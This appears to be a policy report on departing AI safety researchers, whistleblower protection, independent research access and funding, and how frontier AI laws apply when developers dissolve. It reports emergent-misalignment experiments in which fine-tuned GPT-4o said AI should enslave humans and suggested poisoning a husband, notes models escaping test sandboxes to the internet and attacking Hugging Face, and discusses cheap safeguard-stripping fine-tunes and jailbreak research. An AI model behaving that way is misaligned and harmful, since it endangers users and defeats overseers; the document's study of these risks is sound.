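These arguments support confidentiality agreements, secure channels and some firings, but they give almost no support to non-disparagement clauses, because a person can criticise a company without revealing secrets. They also don't justify leaving an employee who has evidence of a serious danger with nobody outside the company to tell. Hospitals and banks hold sensitive information too, and their staff can still report certain dangers to a regulator.

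### What whistleblower laws would protect

Suppose a safety researcher has left an AI company that she knows lets its newest model work with internet access for hours before anyone checks what the model has done. No law forbids this, but she thinks it could lead to a serious cyberattack. She wants to tell an evaluator at a nonprofit such as METR, who could judge whether she is right.

The table shows the main laws she might rely on, along with a federal bill. She couldn't use all of them at once, because which ones apply depends partly on where she worked.

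| Law | Who can use it | Which concerns | Who may hear them | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing serious safety risks; not contractors or unpaid advisers | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
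| New York's Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and trainees | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Protection from retaliation and from liability for the disclosure, and compensation |
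| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Immunity from trade secret claims |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; a version for the defence bill adds contractors | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

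California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not cover her, because it protects a "covered employee" and does not expressly mention people who have left. If she still worked there, she could report the danger to California's attorney general, but only with reasonable cause to believe it came from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.

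SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company had promised in that framework to monitor its models continuously, the practice would no longer be lawful, and she could report it without having to show a catastrophic risk.

Breaking up a safety team may also change who counts as a covered employee under SB 53, whatever the company's motive. A researcher who moves from testing dangerous models to improving a product may no longer be "responsible" for safety risks, and so lose the law's protection for reporting what she learned in her old job. California's general whistleblower law would still cover her, but it mostly protects reports of lawbreaking.

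New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. People who work in the state rely instead on its general labour law, which suits the former researcher better than SB 53. It covers former employees, and no law needs to have been broken if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent danger.

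The EU directive covers the widest range of people. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects volunteers and people whose jobs have ended, possibly including an unpaid collaborator on a safety project. It usually doesn't cover reports of lawful practices, but a researcher could argue that letting a powerful model run unsupervised defeats the purpose of the AI Act's safety rules. The directive also voids contract terms that waive these rights. If a researcher suffers harm after reporting, the company must prove that it acted for another reason. A researcher employed in California, however, might find it hard to enforce a European court's order.

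She could even go public under the directive if the authorities had failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent or obvious danger. But a private conversation with one evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so the directive might not protect her for it, even in circumstances where it would protect her for going public.

The immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to anyone, including contractors and unpaid collaborators. It lets a departing researcher give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover reporting a danger that is lawful, or telling an evaluator who works for neither the government nor a law firm. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out can't recover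 extra damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to tell.

Nothing in the table clearly protects the conversation she wants to have. New York law already covers her concern, and the federal bill would too. The bigger obstacle is that METR, the evaluator, is not an official, a manager or a lawyer. She can give METR her opinion and discuss anything the company has published. To share the confidential facts safely, she would need the company's permission, or a public authority would have to receive her report and ask METR for advice.

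A legislature could close this gap by naming approved evaluators as lawful recipients. To address the companies' security concerns, it could require evaluators to use secure systems and keep the information confidential, and protect the disclosure of only those details needed to explain the danger. The "Right to Warn" signatories proposed something similar, a reporting channel that included an independent expert organisation. Companies could also do this by contract without waiting for a law, as long as the contract still covered people after they left.

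### Where the federal bill stands

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. In August, when all three were still proposals, Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest. If Congress doesn't pass that bill before the current term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

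The most important part of the bill is its protection for people who report dangers that break no law. No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies, and existing protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Federal law has applied the bill's standard, "substantial and specific danger," to government employees for decades, so judges would not have to invent a meaning for it. The bill would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public may never hear about them.

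A right to sue only helps an employee who can show why she was fired. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As in the October firings, the company gave a reason unrelated to safety, and outsiders can't see the evidence. SB 53 addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that her report contributed to her firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

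### When the employer no longer exists

Most of these remedies depend on the employer still being in business. A court can't give someone her job back at a company that has closed, and if she claims lost pay, she may have to compete with other creditors. Internal reporting channels also stop working, because the managers who were supposed to read the reports are gone.

A departing researcher's confidentiality promises may outlast the company. A buyer of the company's assets can acquire its trade secrets and, often, the right to enforce its confidentiality agreements. The buyer would have good reason to stop her from describing faults in a model it had just bought, though it may have little interest in protecting the old managers' reputation. Even if no buyer appears, a cautious researcher may stay silent because she doesn't know who could sue her.

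The trade secret immunity still applies after a company closes because it belongs to the person speaking and requires nothing from the employer. A former employee can also still take evidence of lawbreaking to public authorities, such as a state attorney general, who may be able to act against whoever now runs the model. If a practice was dangerous but lawful, she may have nobody left to warn except the new owner.

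## Safety research by people without an institution

Some researchers who leave a laboratory continue safety work alone or in small groups, as several did after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. They keep their skills but leave behind most of what they worked with.

| What the laboratory supplied | What a researcher can use instead | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, and versions without safety training | Open-weight models, and paid access to finished products | The strongest models, and the stages of training before release |
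| Thousands of chips | Rented chips | Enough computing power to train a large model |
| Logs of incidents and near misses | Published incident reports | Whatever the company left out |
| Colleagues who spot mistakes | Co-authors, mentors and online forums | Critics who have seen the same confidential evidence |
| Company lawyers, and permission to attack the company's models | A lawyer the researcher pays for | The permission |
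| Ethics and security review | A university partner or a commercial review board | Anyone whose approval the researcher has to get |

Security review is easy to undervalue, and someone who runs a hacking test on an AI model from a rented server may have nobody to check the network settings first. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests at two outside organisations, both of which employ specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately left the connection on so that the models could look for their own tools, but Irregular, a security company, had meant to keep its test offline.

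### What outsiders can still use

Open-weight models are the best substitute for access to a laboratory's internal models. A researcher can study their internals, retrain them and keep a copy that no company can retire. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only those of less capable models. Anthropic had given one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access, but few independent researchers can expect the same.

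Anyone with a paid account can query a closed model, but fine-tuning one is getting harder. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027. Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of GPT-4o, but only to current customers, according to a company blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Soon, only a closed model's developer and the developer's partners may be able to run experiments that retrain it.

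### Grants and the price of an experiment

The Anthropic Fellows programme gives a fair idea of what a small project costs. Anthropic offers each fellow $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a mentor from its staff. The stipend and computing come to roughly $127,000 over four months. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper. The next group starts in January 2027, and applicants need good Python programming but no doctorate, according to a notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so they have much the same access as other outsiders.

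At October's price of $2.74 an hour, a monthly budget of $15,000 buys about 5,500 hours on an H100, enough to run seven or eight of the chips continuously. That is enough to fine-tune a mid-sized model many times, but the final training run of Llama 3.1 70B would take more than a century of such budgets. Even running the best open-weight models is expensive. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 accelerators, and if each cost as much as an H100, the monthly budget would cover three and a half days.

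Large grants suit organisations better than individuals, though individuals may apply for some of them. The funder Coefficient Giving typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, lists smaller recent grants of between $5,000 and $100,000. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has $12 million for academics and independent researchers but considers only people whom established experts nominate, because it lacks the staff to assess open applications (*Grantmaking*).

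That last restriction disadvantages people whose best work is confidential, since referees outside their old company can't read it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds this field, is closing. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which promises fast, early grants and tolerance for failure. That should help people who have just left a job and have no new results to show.

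### Emergent misalignment

One of the most influential safety results of 2025 required little more than a paid account. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research group, worked with researchers elsewhere to study how fine-tuning a model on one task changes its behaviour outside that task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they arrived at the result.

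The team assembled 6,000 examples of programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security hole. Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaw. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the set, and as expected, the new model wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate its alignment with human values, it gave a score of 40 out of 100, which made them suspicious. They asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused.

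The model gave surprisingly harmful answers to harmless questions. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested poisoning him. The team called this emergent misalignment, because no such answers had appeared in the training examples. The model could have passed a test that checked only whether it still refused dangerous requests.

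| Training given to GPT-4o | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure answers, with no warning | 20% on selected questions; 5.9% on a larger set |
| The same insecure answers, requested for teaching | No broad misalignment |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Training to stop refusing harmful requests | Much less often than after insecure code |
| No extra training | Almost never |

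The teaching version, a control, used the same answers as the main experiment and changed only the user's request (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something about how it was treating the user, who had asked for flawed code in the teaching version but not in the main experiment.

The 20% figure deserves some caution because it comes from eight questions that the team chose afterwards for their interesting answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The rate was about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. This is the better estimate, and it is still far too high for a product with millions of users.

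The experiment was cheap. In 2024 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o. If an example averages 300 tokens, one run costs

6,000 × 300 ÷ 1,000,000 × $25 = $45

Ten repeats each of the main run and three comparison runs would cost about $1,800, not including the cost of questioning the models. The researchers needed OpenAI's fine-tuning service but not its model weights, data or permission to publish.

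Explaining the effect in GPT-4o required access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders didn't have. OpenAI's own researchers reproduced the effect within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment from insecure code, a remedy outsiders could have tried.

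Giordani, at Princeton, instead examined the internals of an open-weight Qwen model. He argued that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training and exposes the behavior of the underlying model. Work by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI complicates this explanation. Their version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests showed no generally malicious behavior until they trained it on bad advice. Researchers outside OpenAI could not have run that comparison on GPT-4o.

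Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested how common the effect is. They trained each of 12 open-weight models twice, once on secure code and once on insecure code. Only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters, so an independent researcher who could afford only small models might have found nothing. Harmful medical advice had a stronger effect and affected every model they trained on it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) also found high rates of misalignment, from 26.8% to 34.5% of answers to unrelated prompts, after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material.

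Schreiber and Goldstein also found a partial remedy, which is to stop training early. Models trained on insecure code usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, and in five of seven cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This didn't work for medical advice, where the harmful lesson is too close to the behaviour the test measures.

Anyone who adapts an abandoned model should test it on ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones, and save copies during training. A newcomer can do this with open weights but can no longer repeat the original experiment on GPT-4o, because OpenAI has retired the model.

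### Organisations that former staff have built

Companies are more willing to show sensitive material to an organisation than to an individual, because an organisation can sign a confidentiality agreement, keep a secure office and still be there when the next model comes out.

METR, which Beth Barnes founded after working on alignment at OpenAI, has gone furthest in this direction by examining a company's internal practices as well as its models. Its November 2026 report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development drew calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A lone researcher could have tested the public version of Claude but could not have measured how much of Anthropic's work Claude does.

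Miles Brundage started the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) after leaving OpenAI. It works on how outsiders should audit AI companies, including what evidence auditors need to see and how much confidence their results deserve. Its staff can compare practices across companies and draft standards that several might accept, which is difficult for a person working alone who has been employed by only one of them.

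The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, depends much less on access. Its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. The team drew on a wide range of informed opinion, through about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but no company has shared its logs so that the forecasts can be checked.

Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. DAIR works with people affected by AI, such as the workers who label training data and screen violent material. Those workers may tell a trusted organisation things that they would not tell a stranger or an employer and that a company's test results would not show.

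Access to models inside AI companies became a public issue after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that attack, which arose much earlier in development. If so, an independent researcher, however skilled, could not have caught it through a paid account, which gives access only to finished models.

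In November 2026 OpenAI let in Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out embedded assessments (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months there investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's agreement lets them explain publicly what they could not see (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

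The assessors have less access than the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. NPR reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI removes confidential information before the assessors publish. It says they can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its access is valuable because readers will be able to tell whether a finding of no problems came from a restricted search.

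All of this access remains voluntary. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that, in September 2026, the two companies were not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. If companies can turn away a government laboratory, a small nonprofit that publishes something embarrassing has reason to worry about whether it will be invited back. The dispute over METR's contact at OpenAI won't have eased that worry.

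### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A researcher who tests a model without an invitation may break the provider's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards. The most likely penalty is a closed account. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce frames from well-known films, and Midjourney banned him. Losing an account midway through a study can end the project. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from revealing flaws.

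Prosecution is much less likely, but the law is unclear enough to frighten people. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. A Supreme Court ruling in 2021 made it harder to treat misuse of permitted access as a crime. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is uncertain whether "security research" includes testing whether a chatbot gives biased advice or encourages suicide.

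All of this applies less to open-weight models, because a researcher who runs one at home has no account to lose and doesn't access anyone else's computer.

For closed models, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researcher followed established rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect the researcher's account. It also argued that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. This condition is the most important because a company that dislikes a finding can easily convince itself that the researcher meant harm.

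OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, according to a companion article, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

The following month, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept reports of more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone concerned. A shared centre suits AI particularly well because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the rest exposed. Software security has had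 similar coordinating centres since the late 1980s.

HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, has since written a safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier protection for security researchers. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* waives any terms of service that would hinder good-faith research and promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will confirm on request that the research was in good faith.

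The statement covers only the adopting company's own systems, so a researcher who tests a medical chatbot built on another firm's model might need protection from both companies. The statement defines good faith but doesn't name an independent party to judge it, and it contains no express promise to keep accounts open. It meets most of the first request from 2024 and only part of the second.

Companies have been more willing to invite outsiders on terms the companies set. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid people to look for ways around particular safeguards, and OpenAI has described the confidentiality and publication terms it applies to its chosen testers. Such programmes find flaws, but they don't protect researchers who study questions the company would rather avoid.

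### When nobody checks a dangerous result

Independent researchers can also publish dangerous findings without review. Someone working alone who discovers a reliable way to make models help with a biological weapon can post it the same day, while an employee would normally need approval from managers and security staff first.

Truthful AI faced a mild version of this choice. It released its insecure-code examples, which in principle showed everyone how to make a malicious chatbot. But people could already make one more directly by training a model on openly hateful text, and the release let Giordani and others check the result. Publishing was the right decision, though it would be much harder to defend for a method that gave attackers a new ability.

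Voluntary review has the longest history in biology. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. Influenza researchers paused again in 2012, after two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. Peers can evidently restrain researchers in a small field whose members know one another. Many newcomers to AI safety do not belong to such a circle, and a researcher who expects criticism can choose friendlier readers.

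Journals see research late, sometimes after it has already been shared. In 2011, a US advisory board asked the two H5N1 teams to leave out key details, but one team had already described its work at a conference. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. In a 2011 survey of biomedical journals, fewer than a tenth of those that replied had a written policy on research that could be misused. AI researchers usually post a paper online before any journal or conference sees it, as the emergent misalignment team did, so an editor's refusal would hide very little.

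Funders can act before the work begins. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped paying for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and laboratories that depended on the money had to halt them. Of the three kinds of review, review by funders has the best evidence of changing what researchers do. It is unknown whether the pause prevented any harm, and it also interrupted work that could have helped against those diseases. Funders have no control over people who pay for their own experiments, which many can do when a run costs $45.

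The results of reporting a flaw privately to the developer before publishing it are easier to measure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. Between 2019 and 2021, makers fixed about 93% of the flaws it reported under that deadline. The method works because a company can repair its product while the flaw is still secret. It would suit a hosted chatbot, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded or a model whose developer has closed.

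No comparable study shows that peers, funders or journals have kept a hazardous AI result from causing harm. For now, the most practical addition would be a grant condition. A funder could name two experts to read any finding that might help an attacker, pay them for a quick answer, and require the researcher to warn affected developers before publishing. The experts should also have to give reasons for advising secrecy, because reviewers can avoid blame for an attack by always advising it, and the loss of a useful warning is easy to overlook.

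## AI laws that depend on there being a developer

Laws can bind people who don't want a funder's money, but the main laws on advanced AI place most of their duties on whoever trained the model. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. All three determine whether a model is large enough to regulate by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

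### How much computing a model takes

Engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the European Commission's guidelines rely on the same relationship between compute, model size and data.

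For Llama 3.1 70B and its 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a former employee fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, the text of several thousand books:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is 15,000 times less. Meta's 7.0 million GPU-hours for the original model work out to about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour on each H100 chip. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $1,300. The table shows what the computing at each legal threshold would cost at the same rate.

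| Amount of computing | Operations | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The former employee's fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| EU test for modifying a model whose original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | $100,000 |
| EU guide to what counts as a general-purpose model | 10²³ | $300,000 |
| EU test for modifying Llama 3.1 70B (a third of the original) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | $6.4 million |
| EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | $30 million |
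| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $300 million |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and how to contact the company. The developer must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

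Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, so it should cover a cancelled frontier model as well as one awaiting release. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular safety standard. Companies explain whether and how they manage the risks, and the state can hold large developers to their own frameworks.

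Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. If a failing company's revenue drops below $500 million one year, its framework duties and exposure to fines end the following January, although its models may be as dangerous as before.

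New York's law originally differed somewhat from California's, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same tests of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and exempts academic research at New York's universities.

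Unlike California, New York also requires a large developer to file a statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the developer's main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The developer has to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company this size, but with the statement officials would at least know whom to call when a developer starts to fail.

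### Providers in the European Union

The AI Act assigns its duties to a model's "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a guide, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

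The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Its provider must also test it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1 70B is a general-purpose model, but it was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption doesn't apply to it.

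The Act doesn't settle what happens when someone modifies another company's model. The Commission tried to fill that gap with guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the change and any new training data. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

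The next table sets out what each law requires after the developer's circumstances change.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cancels or retires the model | It must still report incidents | It must still report incidents | It must keep the documentation up to date |
| It sells the weights | The buyer isn't covered unless it has trained a frontier model itself | The same, but a large developer has to renew its statement | Unclear if the buyer doesn't modify the model |
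| It dissolves | Nobody has to report | Nobody has to report | Nobody has to update the documentation, though a representative may hold a copy |

Cancelling a project has the least legal effect because the state laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, whether or not the model is still in use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from storing a model, so a company can't treat a dangerous model as outside the law just because it has shelved it.

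### Reports that nobody can file

A company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy still exists and has to obey state law, but SB 53 has gaps once the company dissolves. The law's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and a company with no staff can't discover one. The company's safety framework may disappear when no one renews the website. If the company withheld parts of a published document as trade secrets, SB 53 required it to keep the full version for five years, but the law has no rule for who keeps it after the company is gone.

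Part of the reporting system would still work, because both states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. A former engineer who saw an abandoned model causing harm could therefore alert the authorities. But officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and an outsider would seldom have the logs to prove what happened. Officials could also overlook the engineer's report among those from people who know far less about the model.

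Even a developer that is still in business may not have to report a leak. Under both laws, unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone copied a frontier model from a bankrupt company's server and the theft met no other part of the definition, the administrators could lawfully wait to report it until someone was killed or injured, and the company might have dissolved by then.

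The EU preserves paperwork somewhat better. Article 54 of the AI Act generally requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years. Those records could help investigators after an American developer had closed, but the rule doesn't cover a French developer, which needs no representative, or most open-weight models, whose providers are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

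For high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires member states to decide how authorities will keep access to a provider's documents if it goes bankrupt or stops operating. The Act's rules for general-purpose models contain nothing similar, although extending Article 18 to them would be a modest change.

Providers also have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for models that reached the EU market before August 2025. If the developer of an older model dissolves before then, it may never write the required documentation.

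Losing a developer's records can even change the law for other people. If nobody knows how much computing went into the original model, CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, regulators may use a third of the general 10²³ threshold instead. For someone modifying Llama 3.1 70B, that would cut the limit from 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²², or 63 times less. A start-up that adapts an orphaned model could become its provider after about $100,000 of computing, simply because the developer left poor records. (The replacement limit is 100 times higher for a model with systemic risk.)

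### A former employee with one copy

The former employee's $1,300 training run used one five-thousandth of the compute at which the EU would treat someone who modifies Llama 3.1 70B as the provider of the modified model. If Meta's records of the original training compute had been lost, a lower threshold would apply, but the run would still be 79 times too small to reach it.

SB 53 counts computing separately to classify the model and to classify the person. For the model, the law adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the law the same way. The fine-tuned Llama therefore has a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only 16 times below the threshold. If the fine-tuning alone counted, the total would be 240,000 times below it.

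That larger gap matters in deciding whether the person is a frontier developer, which the law defines as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. If the former employee had fine-tuned a leaked model that was already above 10²⁶, the altered copy would still be a frontier model. But if that model were ten times the size of Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuning it on the same billion tokens would take only about 1/24,000 of the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the original training counts toward the employee's total too, but the argument is weak because the former employer "used" those chips, years earlier.

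A frontier model's only frontier developer can therefore be the company that lost it. That company would have to report an injury caused by an unauthorised modification, if it still existed and found out about the injury. New York's law expressly covers individuals, so the employee's exemption doesn't come from working alone.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate test for fine-tuning. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a very large model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That much computing would cost around $90 million at October's prices, so the test would have covered a rival company but not a former employee.

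The EU has more room to act against a small modification that does great harm. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the test under the guidelines is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". On that reading, a training run that used little compute but stripped the safeguards from a very capable model might qualify. But the Commission's FAQ describes the rule more narrowly, as applying "specifically" above one third, and a former employee could reasonably rely on that description.

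Compute is a particularly poor measure of how far a modification changes behaviour. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o give malicious answers came to perhaps 1.8 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would take less than 10¹⁸ operations, nearly three million times less than the EU's one-third limit. A former employee who uses the modified model for fraud or hacking can still go to prison under ordinary law, but the AI laws wouldn't have required any test or warning beforehand.

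### A buyer that has trained nothing

SB 53 covers people who train frontier models and does not mention people who buy them. If an investment firm bought a frontier model's weights at a bankruptcy auction and offered the model to the public unchanged, it would apparently have no duties under the law, however rich it was. A buyer such as Google would probably have to include the model in its framework, because Google trains its own frontier models.

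If the firm bought the developer's shares instead of its weights, the company that trained the model would survive and keep its duties. The buyer's revenue might then count towards the $500 million, since the two companies would be affiliates. Bankruptcy sales usually transfer assets, which leaves the duties with a company that will soon dissolve.

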